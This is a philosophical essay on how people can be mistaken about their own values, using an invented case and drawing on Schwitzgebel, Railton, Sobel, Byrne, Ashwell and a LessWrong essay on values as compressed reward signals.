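# Being wrong about what you value: estimates of one's own values and the values themselves

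## What it means to have a belief about one's own values

People hold beliefs about what they value, and some of those beliefs are false. Someone who says "I thought I wanted to live in the country, but then I tried it" is reporting a false one. Philosophers study such beliefs as part of self-knowledge, a term the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) uses for knowledge of one's own mental states. Psychologists encounter them whenever they ask people what they prefer, and decision theorists whenever they try to infer a person's preferences from her choices. In the sense that matters to all three, a value is what a person actually cares about, as distinct from what she believes or says she cares about. Her estimate of that value is her belief about it, which she may hold with more or less confidence.

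The speaker who tried the country claims both that she believed she wanted country life and that she did not want it, or not in the way she supposed. "I used to want to live in the country" would instead mean that the want was real and has since gone. English speakers easily distinguish these claims, which would be strange if they had only changing urges to report. When a cat takes to a new food and stops eating it a week later, its behaviour has changed, but nobody supposes that the cat was mistaken about its own tastes.

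A remark like this can itself be wrong. Perhaps the speaker did want country life and stopped wanting it during the first winter. But it would be odd if every such remark were wrong, and the same pattern appears in small matters. In *What Do You Really Want?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Quassim Cassam describes a diner who orders a gin and tonic and realises, when it arrives, that it was not what she wanted. Eric Marcus's *Knowing what you Want* starts with a hungry person reading a menu. He may later regret his choice, so he can be wrong about what he wants, and therefore there is something for him to know. Bertrand Russell, in *Analysis of Mind*, thought that what people think they desire differs so often from what will satisfy them that any theory of desire must allow for it. Russell judges desires by satisfaction, but a person can want things that bring her little of it,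 as a parent does who gets up at four in the morning for a sick child. A disappointing trial is therefore evidence about what someone wanted, but it may not settle the question.

### Value, estimate, report and choice

Take an invented case. Ruth tells her friends at dinner that she values solitude, and that she has booked a cabin for two weeks alone. Four things need separate names:

- Her value is what she in fact cares about. It may be solitude, or it may be quiet, or distance from her office.
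- Her estimate is what she believes she values, with whatever confidence she has in it.
- Her report is the sentence she says at dinner, or says to herself on the drive up.
- Her choice is the booking.

Writers disagree about what kind of fact a value is, but almost all of them distinguish values from ideals. Spencer Greenberg (2018), in *Intrinsic Values*, calls a value intrinsic when a person values something for itself and would still value it if it caused nothing else. Money fails his test, since few people would care about banknotes that hyperinflation had made useless. He regards a person's intrinsic values as an empirical fact about her brain, and he warns that deciding what one ought to value does not change that fact overnight. Ruth may admire hermits and think a serious person should like being alone, yet not value solitude. A person can also want something despite having good reason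 not to want it, as Cassam's drinker may still want gin after his doctor has told him to cut down. Krista Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, illustrates the distinction with Katherine, a young mother who hears the words "have another" in her head while she watches her son sleep. Katherine has to find out whether she wants a second child as well as decide what to pursue.

A person's choices can cast doubt on what they believe and say they value, but choices alone are limited evidence of the value itself. In *Self-Ignorance*, Eric Schwitzgebel says, sincerely, that he values family over work. Yet he leaves early for work and comes home late, his mind drifts to philosophy on family holidays, and he takes more delight in his own rising prestige than in his son's successes at school. His wife asks whether he really believes what he says. Her question is fair, but much of the support for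 it comes from his delight and his drifting mind. His hours alone would support it far less, since a man may work late to pay a mortgage.

Choices can also be misleading in situations like Ruth's. In the field experiment that opens *Hello, stranger?* (2021), researchers told some London-area train commuters to talk to a stranger and compared them with others who sat in solitude or travelled under a control condition. The talkers reported a more positive experience, and commuters correctly expected talking to be more pleasant. Strangers on trains still mostly ignore each other, and the researchers point to people's concerns about starting a conversation. An observer who concluded from the passengers' silence that they valued solitude would have misread those concerns.

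### Four ways the statement can fail

Ruth told her friends that she wanted to spend two weeks alone in the cabin, but she drives home after four days, so something she told them was wrong.

She may have been wrong only about the cabin. If it stood beside a sawmill, she never got the solitude she paid for. She may still be right that she values solitude, in which case she needs a different cabin. Greenberg describes a more serious case where a young person who prizes autonomy associates having little money with having little autonomy, goes into finance, and notices thirty years later that the career has left her with little autonomy. He calls this a value trap. She valued autonomy from the start but misjudged what would provide it.

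Or she may have been wrong about her own value. The cabin was silent and the weather held, yet by the third morning she was driving to the village to stand in the bakery queue. She now thinks she wanted a rest from an office where people interrupt her all day, and mistook that for a love of being alone. Greenberg illustrates the same mistake with someone who asks himself whether he values a pile of gold coins for itself. He rules out buying a pirate ship or a crown with it and still finds the coins appealing, but only because he has assumed, without noticing, that he could turn them into a golden statue of himself, so what he values is the statue. Greenberg also reports misreading his own values. After reading philosophy, he concluded that all his values beyond himself and his circle concerned the happiness and suffering of conscious beings. He later decided that he also cared about people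 believing true things and about not doing great harm on the way to helping.

Ruth may have been insincere. Perhaps a cousin had invited her to a wedding that fortnight, and "I need solitude" was the politest way to decline. Her estimate of her own values could then be accurate, but her friends would not have heard it. She could also misstate her belief without being dishonest, by saying "solitude" when she means "quiet".

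Finally, her value may have changed since she last checked. At twenty-five she went walking alone every summer and loved it, and at fifty, with her children gone from home, she still goes by what she learned about herself then. Greenberg thinks that intrinsic values change as people reflect on them, and he advises against relying entirely on one that is still changing.

Only the Ruth of the silent cabin has misread what she values. The out-of-date Ruth also holds a false belief by the time she books, but her belief was once correct, and she failed to check whether it still was. The two mistakes can feel identical to the person making them, and telling "I thought I wanted it" from "I used to want it" then requires evidence about the earlier time. If Ruth also cut her walks short and went looking for company when she was young, she was probably mistaken all along.

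### How evidence moves a belief

A person who holds a belief with some degree of confidence can adjust that confidence in response to evidence. Suppose Ruth arrives at the silent cabin 80 per cent confident that she values solitude, and gives the other 20 per cent to the idea that she only wanted a rest from her office. On the third evening she feels lonely and restless. Suppose also (the figures are invented) that one in five people who value solitude would feel like that by the third evening, and three in five of those who only wanted a rest. Of a hundred women in Ruth's position, eighty would value solitude, and sixteen of those would be restless. Twenty would only have wanted a rest, and twelve of those would be restless. Sixteen of the twenty-eight restless women value solitude, so Ruth's confidence should fall from 80 per cent to about 57 per cent. The general method is Bayes' rule,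 which multiplies the starting probability of each idea by the probability of the observation if that idea is true, and then compares the results, here 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.6. Her confidence falls because restlessness is three times as likely if she only wanted a rest. Beside the sawmill, both kinds of women would be about equally likely to feel restless, so she could learn almost nothing about herself from a bad evening there.

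After one uncomfortable evening, Ruth still leans towards solitude, which seems right. Stronger evidence can overturn an estimate at once. In an example Cassam takes from Proust, the narrator Marcel assumes he no longer loves Albertine until he hears that she has gone. His anguish is far more likely if he still loves her than if he has stopped. On one account, feelings of this kind are the main evidence people have about their values, though a friend's remark or a memory of last summer can also be evidence.

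### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to treat the estimate as if it were the value. A person who does this has in effect set her confidence at 100 per cent, and no count can change it, because if all hundred women value solitude, so do all the restless ones. Few people would claim such certainty outright. More often they reach it gradually, by blaming every disappointment on the circumstances. Ruth blames the damp in her first cabin, the bad bed in the second and the busy time of year for the third, so she never tests her belief that she loves solitude.

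Philosophers have defended versions of the claim that people know their own minds with certainty. *The limits of self-knowledge* critically examines one version, the thesis that sincere avowals of current mental states are incorrigible, meaning that nobody could ever have overriding reason to think one false. By contrast, a person is infallible about a mental state if she cannot be mistaken about being in it. Hardly anyone now believes in infallibility across the whole of mental life, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short counterexample. Kate's therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother, and she believes him. He is wrong, and she does trust her mother, so she now holds a false belief about her own attitude.

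Narrower claims of certainty are more plausible, especially about sensations such as pain, but they are less promising for values. Schwitzgebel thinks people know their trivial preferences well (vanilla over chocolate, this evening) because little else depends on them, and know their central values poorly. His argument relies on the view that an attitude is a whole pattern of action, feeling and assumption. Someone who thinks a value is whatever a person endorses on reflection can answer that Schwitzgebel knows quite well that he values his family more, and fails to live accordingly. On that view he is right about his values in this case, but he is not infallible, since people can also be wrong about what they would endorse if they thought longer.

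It is also a mistake to treat every avowal as a guess that anyone may overrule. Russell comes close to this view. He held that people discover their own motives as they discover other people's, by watching what they do and inferring the desire that would prompt it. If that were their only evidence, a sister who had watched Ruth for forty years might have as good a claim to know Ruth's values as Ruth has. But Ruth has evidence that her sister lacks. Lawlor's Katherine, for example, lingers over the memory of a newborn's weight and notices a pang, possibly envy, at a friend's pregnancy, and nobody else would know of these things unless she mentioned them. Katherine can misinterpret them, and Lawlor is clear that no sign guarantees she is right, but her conclusion still deserves more weight than a bystander's hunch because she has better evidence.

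Some philosophers go further and deny that an avowal is normally a conclusion from evidence. On expressivist views, "I'm so happy" comes directly from the happiness, much as a wince comes from pain, and listeners ordinarily presume it is true. On another view, saying "I want to go to the beach" partly commits the speaker to acting like someone who wants to. On either view, answering "no, you don't" would misunderstand what the speaker was doing. These accounts are more convincing for passing moods and plans than for something as large as a love of solitude, but they help explain first-person authority, the weight normally given to a person's word about what she wants or thinks.

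In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin described how disregard for that standing can lead to political coercion. The first step is the claim, which may be true, that a person does not see what would be good for him. The second is the claim that a hidden "real" self within him already wants this good, whatever he says and feels. Anyone who accepts the second claim can ignore people's actual wishes, and even bully or torture them, in the name of what they truly want. Berlin objected to the pretence that a person coerced for his own good has thereby chosen it, though he did not think such coercion is always wrong.

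Ruth's brother hears about the bakery queue, cancels her next cabin and books her on a coach tour because he thinks she "really" values company. Her doubts about solitude don't show that he is right. She still thinks it 57 per cent likely that she values being alone, and the rival explanation was that she needed a rest from her office, which wouldn't justify a coach tour. Even if he guessed her values correctly, it would remain an open question whether he had the right to cancel her booking. Expertise doesn't make it safe to overrule someone either, since Kate formed her false belief by accepting what a professional told her about her own mind.

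## What would make such a belief true or false

Kate's belief about her mother was false because Kate did trust her, whatever she and her therapist had concluded. Likewise, if Ruth is wrong to think that she values solitude, some fact about her must make that belief false. The fact could be about a structure in her mind, a pattern in what she finds rewarding, or what she would want if she knew more. Ruth could be right on one of these accounts and badly wrong on another.

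### A structure in the mind

On the most literal view, Ruth's values are a structure in her mind that guides her when she judges things good or bad, and that sits at a higher level than her passing urges and pleasures. She cannot inspect this structure directly, so she has to estimate what it is like, and her estimate is false where it misdescribes the structure.

Sotala (2016) tries to describe the structure in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, a paper on what a machine would have to learn in order to learn people's values. He first explains why a ranking of options is inadequate. In a task called Less Is More, a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and gets the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five even though they understand the rule. An observer who inferred their preferences from the results would conclude that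 they prefer fewer treats.

Sotala therefore looks for what produces the choice, using an idea from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from reward. In that theory, reward is what the agent receives in a situation, and the value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from then on, given how it will behave. A strong position in a board game has a high value even before it has brought any reward. A brain that learns this way has to group situations that lead to similar rewards, and Sotala suggests that people use concepts to do this. A child who is often happy among friends forms a concept of friendship, comes to associate it with a pleasant feeling, and begins to care about friendship for its own sake. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts of this kind, and that the feelings attached to them at least partly reflect how much reward the brain expects.

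If that is right, Ruth's belief is about something that exists whether or not she thinks about it, and she could in principle be wrong about every one of her values. In practice, the attached feelings would give her clues. If she turns gloomy whenever she pictures an empty cabin, she has some reason to doubt that she loves being alone.

A more serious difficulty for the account is that there may be more than one structure. Wanting and liking depend on distinct processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala counts liking rather than wanting, because wanting something without liking it seems closer to a compulsion than to a value, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also notes that the brain may contain several reinforcement-learning mechanisms, and that his framework is not yet specific enough to yield new predictions. If Ruth craves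 solitude every Friday and dislikes it every Saturday, one mechanism might make her belief true and another might make it false, and nobody can yet say which of them her belief is about.

### The shortest description of what a person enjoys

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, drops the assumption that values must exist somewhere in the head. It describes a television showing an unfamiliar object called a squirgle. A one-off computer program generated the video, so no real squirgle exists. A viewer can still recognise the squirgle when it reappears, predict that its shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch on it. Similarly, a reader who thinks Harry Potter has an older brother is mistaken, even though Harry Potter does not exist.

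On the essay's account, a person's values are "a thing" in this sense, and the screen on which they appear is her reward signals. These are her brain's responses, such as liking, disgust and relief, to what she experiences or imagines. Her values exist to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes many of those signals. Suppose Ruth keeps a diary of five hundred things she has enjoyed or hated. Copying out the whole diary would describe her reactions. But if "she likes quiet and hates interruptions" reproduces most of it, that sentence plus a list of exceptions will be far shorter, and the sentence describes something she values. Her own estimate of her values is mistaken where it fits her reactions worse than the best short description does.

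The authors admit they are making an empirical bet that a person's reward signals compress in this way. If the signals don't, they write, a sceptic who denied that her estimates were estimates of anything would be "entirely correct". Even signals that compress well may leave some questions open. In the discussion below the essay, the authors compare values to the temperature of an ideal gas. In the statistical model they have in mind, someone who knew the speed of every particle would still be very slightly uncertain about the temperature. If "likes quiet" and "likes being unobserved" fit Ruth's diary equally well, and would predict different reactions only in a silent monastery full of monks, it is hard to see what mistake she makes by believing either.

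On this account, a person can still be wrong about most of what she values, since people overlook and forget many of their reactions. But she cannot have a value that would never show in anything she enjoyed or disliked.

One reader of the essay tested that restriction with a thought experiment in which your brain loses all its reward signals, so that nothing disgusts or excites you, and somebody hands you a controller that can program them back in. The reader thought you would use your old values to decide which rewards to restore, which suggests that the values were never just a pattern in the rewards. In reply, the authors described a messaging company that loses its main database and refills it from temporary copies, even though the main database is the authoritative record in normal operation. The analogy explains how the restoration could work, but in using it the authors also concede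 that something in the head preserves a person's values while her rewards are gone, much as you would expect on the structural account.

### What a better-informed self would want

The third account appeals to an idealized version of the person. The philosopher Peter Railton imagines that an ordinary person, A, gains full information and unlimited powers of imagination. He then asks this improved A "what he would want his nonidealized self A to want", as quoted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of his book of that name. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill because he is dehydrated and who craves a glass of milk. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would know this and would want the actual Lonnie to want water. The indirect wording is needed because the informed Lonnie may not be thirsty himself.

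Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value more generally as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. In the symposium where his paper first appeared, Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Michael Smith explains why a person's actual desires can be a poor guide to what she values. Tiredness, illness or despair can stop her wanting what she still judges to be good. A woman who loses interest in her friends during a depression may value them as much as ever.

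Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes errors in both directions. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. Someone else has no desire for pineapple, but only because he has never tasted it, and he would love it. The possible error is larger here than when values are a pattern in a person's rewards. A person might describe every reaction she has ever had correctly and still be wrong, because she has never come across the information that would change her mind.

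However, Sobel and Railton are writing about what is good for a person, and their theory works less well as an account of what she cares about. The woman does want to marry her sweetheart, but she is mistaken about what the marriage would be like. The theory is most plausible for Ruth when "informed" means knowing what a fortnight alone would be like for her, and less plausible when it means knowing everything.

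Another philosopher, David Enoch, asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things valuable should prefer informed desires to actual ones. Sobel reports that Enoch compares this with checking a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, even with a flat battery. Sobel replies that someone trying to find her favourite ice cream clears her palate between flavours and makes sure she is not still tasting toothpaste, so that she reacts to the ice cream itself. She need not suppose that one flavour is best apart from anyone's reactions.

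This is a good defence of informed desires as a theory of what is good for someone. For a theory of what she already cares about, it might be better to accept the comparison with the watch. Ruth would then judge her own values more reliably when she is rested and well informed, but the values themselves would consist in something else, perhaps a structure in her mind or a pattern in her rewards.

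Other critics doubt that a person's informed self could serve as the standard for her values. Rosati (1995) raises two objections in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. In one, a person freely points out her friends' faults, and her informed self would need empathy to understand how much this hurts them. If she has no empathy herself, she may not care what this empathetic adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because a chocolate-loving version of himself would want it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. This reply gives a blunt woman a reason to listen only if she would like to be kinder.

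Rosati's other objection is that some lives are too different for one person to compare. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach does not change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness does, because she has to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either. Someone who could fully appreciate both would be too changeable to have a settled character from which to prefer one.

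Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had already called the approach unworkable. The pseudonymous writer Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism*. If the adviser lives through the possible lives one after another and remembers them all, she will know too much to live the later ones as an ordinary person would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, the verdicts she reaches in different lives could contradict each other. Murphy (1999) quotes the underlying thought that the limitations the theory removes help to shape what people can value. For example, a woman with endless time and perfect knowledge might see no value in two quiet weeks.

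Gwern replies that the argument requires an adviser who never errs, and that no one could meet that standard under any moral theory. A commenter adds that anyone can judge an easy case, such as a day with a good book against a day of beatings by angry baboons. Another commenter suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable.

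Norlin points out that Rosati argues only against requiring complete information, and that she might accept a theory based on what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues for a further limit, because what my informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what it could reliably convey to me. These more modest versions seem the best available. They also reduce how wrong a person can be about what she values. Ruth could be wrong about whether she would still want solitude after a winter of it, but there may be no answer to whether she prefers solitude to a life she could live only by becoming somebody else.

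### Changed value or changed belief

Telling "I thought I wanted it" from "I used to want it" takes evidence about the earlier time. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* proposes a way to interpret that evidence. Suppose a viewer notices a feathery patch on the squirgle in a video. If the earlier frames show the patch too, only her belief about the squirgle has changed. If they consistently show a different squirgle, the squirgle itself has changed.

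The authors apply this to someone who thinks he values power, even at some cost to other people. When the chance comes, he is far more squeamish than he expected about the idea of gaining power at others' expense. On reflection, he realises that he would have been squeamish at any earlier time, so he had misjudged his values and they haven't changed. The authors contrast this with pregnancy and ageing, where it makes sense to say that a person's values have changed because the body produces different rewards before and after, consistently and over long periods.

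The weak point in the power example is the phrase "would have been". A man of fifty who asks how he would have felt at twenty may project his present feelings onto his younger self. A written record is better evidence, though it may not be enough, as an invented example shows.

Ruth spends eight evenings alone and rates each one out of ten. The first four are in September, after days in a crowded office, and she rates them 7, 8, 7 and 8. In October she starts working by herself at home, and she rates the next four evenings 4, 3, 4 and 3. These ratings stand in for her reward signals. To compare how compactly different rules describe the ratings, each rule gets three penalty points for every number, date or condition it contains, and one for every point by which it misses a rating. The last column adds a ninth evening, which comes later.

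| Rule for evenings alone | Cost of the rule | Misses over eight evenings | Total | Total after the ninth evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 3 | 16 | 19 | 22 |
| 7 until October, then 4 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| 7 after a crowded day, 4 after a quiet one | 9 | 4 | 13 | 14 |

A single fixed rating describes the eight evenings badly, while the other two rules describe them equally well. If the rule with the date is right, Ruth valued solitude in September and then stopped, so her September belief that she loved solitude was true. If the rule with the condition is right, she has valued relief from crowds all along, and that belief was false even though every evening seemed to confirm it. We cannot tell from the diary which rule is right, because she left the office at the same time as her days became quiet.

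In November Ruth's old employer calls her in for a day of meetings. She goes home to an empty house and rates the evening 8. The rule with the condition predicted 7 and the rule with the date predicted 4. The rule with the condition, on which her values stayed constant, has now missed by a total of 14 points, compared with 17 for the rule with the date. A rating of 3 would have reversed those totals. Ruth had to return to the old conditions for a day to find this out, because rereading her diary could not have settled it.

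The result also depends on how many points each number, date or condition adds to the score. If each added ten, "always 5" would beat the other two over the first eight evenings, by 26 points to 34, and the swings in Ruth's ratings would count as noise. Over sixteen evenings with the same pattern, the other two would be ahead again, by 38 to 42. Anyone who applies the test to a short record is therefore relying partly on a prior opinion about how complicated people's values are.

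A commenter on the essay raised a similar case about rats. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but Sotala describes experiments in which rats deprived of salt came to want and like them, and showed the wanting before they had tasted salt in their deprived state. The commenter thought it more illuminating to say that the rats had always valued homeostasis, the body's stable internal balance, than to say that they had switched from disliking salt to valuing it. The authors agreed that if one valuation describes the rewards better than two, the rats' values did not change. A rat can run short of salt many times, so a single rule with a condition soon becomes the better description, despite its added complexity. And since the rats wanted the salt before they could learn that it now tasted good, they were presumably sensitive to their own salt level before they were deprived.

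Pregnancy then looks less clear-cut than the authors suggest. If a woman develops an aversion to coffee in each of three pregnancies and loses it after each birth, that fits a constant valuation of coffee that depends on whether she is pregnant. But a love for her child that lasts the rest of her life is better described as a new value.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about how the brain learns from reward, raised a different worry about the test in the comments. He argued that people sort their feelings into "what I want" and "something interfering with me" partly by whether they like the idea of themselves acting on those feelings. In his example, an allergy pill makes someone more and more tired. At first she blames the pill. Later she gives up on work and her New Year's resolutions and goes to bed, and by then she treats the tiredness as what she wants. The authors replied that someone can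 value a thing and separately value, or dislike, being a person who pursues it, and that their account can include both. It can, but Byrnes's example is a good reason to trust dated ratings over a person's sense of which feelings are really hers.

### Whether the mistake was only about the thing

A sceptic can grant all these changes of mind and still deny that any of them is a discovery about values. On this view, someone who tries a thing and finds it disappointing has learned what the thing is like. If she later turns away from something she used to love, her values have changed. We can explain both cases without supposing that she was wrong about a value she already had.

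The sceptic is right about many cases. Ruth beside the sawmill learned about a cabin. Lonnie wanted to feel better from the start, and he has to learn a fact about milk. But Ruth knew before she reached the silent cabin that it would be quiet and that nobody else would be there. She misjudged how she would respond to it. The sceptic may answer that she learned "what solitude is like", but that phrase now includes her own response. If she lent the cabin to a friend who was happy there for the whole fortnight, the difference would lie in the two women, and Ruth had misjudged that difference. The man who wanted power is an even harder case for the sceptic, because he knew that his rise would hurt other people.

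The objection is much stronger when the thing is new. Suppose Sobel's reluctant eater tastes pineapple for the first time and loves it. Whether he valued it before depends on what values are. If they are concepts with feelings attached, he probably didn't, because no reward had been attached to that taste, though he may already have cared for things that were sweet and sharp. If they are the most compact description of his rewards, and "likes sweet, sharp fruit" fits his record, that description already covered pineapple. If they are what he would want when fully informed, he valued it all along. Some psychologists think that in such cases people construct the preference when asked, and some philosophers think that interpreting oneself can create the desire. Both ideas are less convincing for power or solitude, because an adult has decades of reactions to them to be right or wrong about.

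### Values that never settle

Byrnes also objects to the idea of learning about one's values at all. Learning about something implies that there is a fact about it and that one's beliefs are, on the whole, getting closer to that fact. He agrees that desires shift as people learn and think, but he does not believe they converge on anything.

Sotala's paper gives him some support. When a person reasons her way through a moral dilemma, the intuition on the losing side may grow weaker and so count for less in the next dilemma. The order in which she meets the dilemmas could therefore determine which values she ends up with. One commenter on the Harry Potter essay imagines growing up among children with a puritan work ethic and coming to feel good about dutiful work. With parents who set puzzles, the same child might have come to love the moment of insight instead. These two lives would not necessarily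 lead to the same values in old age.

One could answer Byrnes by claiming only that people reason as if there were a fact about what they value, leaving open whether there is one. That weaker claim is true, but it doesn't settle whether anyone ever learns anything about their own values.

We should not expect estimates of something that changes to converge. A weather station's temperature readings do not settle on a single value over the year, but each can still be right or wrong about the air that day. Similarly, Ruth can be wrong this autumn about what she values this autumn, even if she valued something else at twenty-five and will value something else again at seventy. Her values only have to stay stable long enough for her reactions on some evenings to help predict her reactions on others. If her reactions have no pattern, Byrnes is right about her, as the essay already concedes. The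 essay does not estimate how many people are like that.

This answer is less helpful to the full-information account, which defines Ruth's values by what she would want after an ideal course of learning. If the order of the lessons affects what she ends up wanting, equally well-informed versions of Ruth will disagree, and the theory gives no way to decide which of them to believe. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this kind of non-convergence a recurring problem for dispositional theories. A defender can reply that some lives are incomparable, and that Ruth can be right or wrong about her values only where all her informed selves agree. They might all prefer a week alone to her brother's coach tour but disagree about whether she should live alone permanently.

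## How people find out what they want

Suppose a friend offers Ruth the silent cabin again for a week in spring and asks whether she wants it. She has to answer from something available to her, such as a thought or feeling about the cabin, because she can't consult her ideally informed selves or inspect a structure in her own head. Philosophers disagree about what she starts from. Some also deny that she is finding anything out, because they think a person ordinarily settles what she wants by making up her mind.

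### Privileged and peculiar access

People seem to know their own wants better than other people's, and in a different way. In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne distinguishes these two claims with an example. Jim believes that he wants tea. He also believes that his officemate Pam wants coffee, because she normally has one at this time and is heading for the kitchen. But Pam drank her coffee earlier and wants a chocolate biscuit.

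Jim's belief about what he wants is more secure than his belief about what Pam wants. Byrne calls this privileged access, meaning that the beliefs people form about their own minds in the usual way are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other minds. Jim also has a way of finding out what he wants that works only on himself, which Byrne calls peculiar access. He can tell that he wants tea while sitting quietly, but he has to ask Pam what she wants or watch what she does.

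Someone may have her own way of telling that she is anxious or depressed and still be less reliable about it than the people she lives with, so peculiar access need not be privileged. Byrne recalls the joke that behaviourists greet people with "You're fine! How am I?" and remarks that, for moods, this is close to ordinary wisdom.

Some claims about one's own desires are also easier to doubt than others. Hardly anyone would dispute that Jim wants tea, but people might well question whether he really wants to run the company or stay single for ever. Byrne thinks Jim has authority about the tea because he drinks it and is visibly satisfied, and that politeness has little to do with it. Experiments that compare stated preferences with choices test how often people's behaviour supports what they say about their other desires. Ruth has peculiar access, since nobody else can notice what goes through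 her mind when she pictures the cabin. Whether she has privileged access to something as large as a love of solitude depends on how good her method is.

### Looking at the option

Much of the recent debate goes back to a remark about belief by the philosopher Gareth Evans. If you ask someone whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he considers the state of the world, not his own mind. Byrne turns this into a rule: if something is so, believe that you believe it. The rule hardly ever goes wrong, because anyone who reasons from "it is raining" already believes that it is raining, even if the rain stopped an hour ago. It works only in the first person. Jim can't conclude that Pam believes he has a coin in his pocket just because he has one.

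One short inference would then explain why access to beliefs is both privileged and peculiar, without any inner scanner that detects mental states. Byrne also argues against a separate scanner for sensations. If there were one, it could break down while the rest of the mind worked normally. A person with a broken scanner would know her beliefs but could tell that her shin itched only by noticing that she was scratching it. There don't seem to be any such people.

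People often want things that are not going to happen, so they can't tell whether they want something by asking whether it will happen. In Byrne's main example, a companion asks whether he wants to eat at the sushi bar across town or the Indian restaurant across the street. He thinks about the food, the décor and the bother of crossing town, which are mostly facts about the restaurants. He decides the Indian restaurant is the better choice and says he wants to go there. This suggests the rule "If φing is the best option, believe that you want to φ", where φ stands for any action.

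Byrne rejects that rule because it misses some wants and invents others. It misses one if he would also love to eat at the sushi bar, and knows it, but ranks it second. It invents one if he dislikes both cuisines and finds his companion tedious, but knows that the man would take offence if he cancelled and would refuse to publish his poems. The Indian restaurant is then still the best option, so he goes, but he knows while eating there that he does not want to be there.

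His revised rule is "If φing is a desirable option, believe that you want to φ". An option is desirable in this sense if it is, for example, pleasant, delectable or excellent. Dinner with the bore is undesirable even though it ranks first, while the second-ranked dinner at the sushi bar is desirable. A person who follows the rule moves in one step from a judgment about the option to a belief about what she wants.

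People can be wrong when they infer that they want something because it is desirable. Byrne imagines a man lying miserably on a sofa who knows that a bike ride by the river would be desirable, since the sun is out and the exercise would cheer him up, but who doesn't want to go. If the man followed the rule, he would falsely believe that he wanted to ride, a kind of error that the rule for belief doesn't allow. Byrne argues that the rule for desire is still reliable, because people mostly want what they judge desirable. It is also a rule of thumb that other information can block, much as a trusted forecast can stop someone from inferring rain from dark clouds. The man knows that he intends to stay on the sofa, that he can't both stay and cycle, and that staying is neither desirable nor better overall. If he wanted to ride, he would have no reason not to get up, so he doesn't conclude that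 he wants to.

A critic might call the method circular, because nobody can judge an option desirable without first knowing what she wants. Byrne answers with a philosopher deciding whether to join a discussion in the department lounge. He asks himself whether the others would applaud his remarks or whether he would make an embarrassing mistake, not whether he wants to join in. The answer seems right for considerations like these, but "tasty" is harder, since the same dish is tasty to one diner and not to another. Byrne says that someone trying a dish for the first time attends to its flavour, and adds that rats can detect a good taste without, presumably, knowing much about themselves. This deals with food someone is already tasting, but it is less help to Ruth, who has to judge in January how a week alone in April would be.

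### When judging and wanting come apart

Ashwell (2012), in *Deep, dark…or transparent?*, argues that the sofa example is a more serious problem than it looks. If the sofa is comfortable and staying on it takes no effort, then staying is desirable too. Byrne's block no longer applies, because it required staying to have nothing desirable about it, yet the person on the sofa can still know that she doesn't want to exercise. The problem isn't limited to laziness. Ashwell judges that having children in a loving and supportive home would be valuable, but she finds no desire in herself to have them, and she thinks the childless life she intends to lead is also desirable in many ways. According to the rule, she should believe that she wants children.

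She adds that Byrne's block comes too late. If there is nothing to be said for staying on the sofa, someone's only reason for intending to stay is that they don't want to exercise, so they must know what they want before they know what they intend. This is less convincing than the case of the children, because people can stay on a sofa without having decided to for any reason.

Byrne replied in a 2018 book that one drawback, such as the effort of cycling, can outweigh all the good features. Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, develops this reply by requiring a judgment about the option as a whole. In his example, he values music and knows a great tuba teacher, but he lacks the time and the instrument would hurt his back. Learning the tuba is therefore undesirable overall, and he rightly concludes that he doesn't want to learn it. The person on the comfortable sofa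 may likewise think exercise is good in some ways but bad overall.

She may also think it good overall and still not want it. Roche accepts this, and says that she could then know she lacks the desire from evidence about herself, as she might know this about someone else. He says something similar about Sinclair, a smoker who has decided that he urgently needs to quit but keeps checking his watch before his break and cannot stop picturing a cigarette. Roche suggests that Sinclair may have an urge rather than a desire. If it is a desire, this evidence can override what Sinclair would conclude about his desire from the drawbacks of smoking.

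The appeal to urges somewhat weakens the theory, since a defender could relabel any awkward desire as an urge. The appeal to evidence is more plausible, but it concedes a good deal. Roche argues that judgments and desires usually align because they have common causes. His interest in personal identity, for example, makes him want to watch a television series about it and also makes him think it worth watching. That is surely true of most everyday choices, but when a person is wrong about her values, her judgments and desires often don't match. If Ruth admires hermits and thinks that solitude would be good for her, Byrne's rule leads her to believe that she wants it, even if she doesn't.

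Ashwell explains that people can believe something is desirable without wanting it, often because they learned that it is desirable from others. Her dentist tells her that flossing is desirable, and she believes it without coming to want to floss. Someone may also still believe that an old hobby is worthwhile after it has lost its appeal. She therefore proposes that an outward-looking method of finding out what one wants should start from how an option appears. Another glass of wine can look attractive to a drinker who thinks it would be a bad idea, just as two lines can look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. The wine looks good to the drinker, and that is how she knows she wants it.

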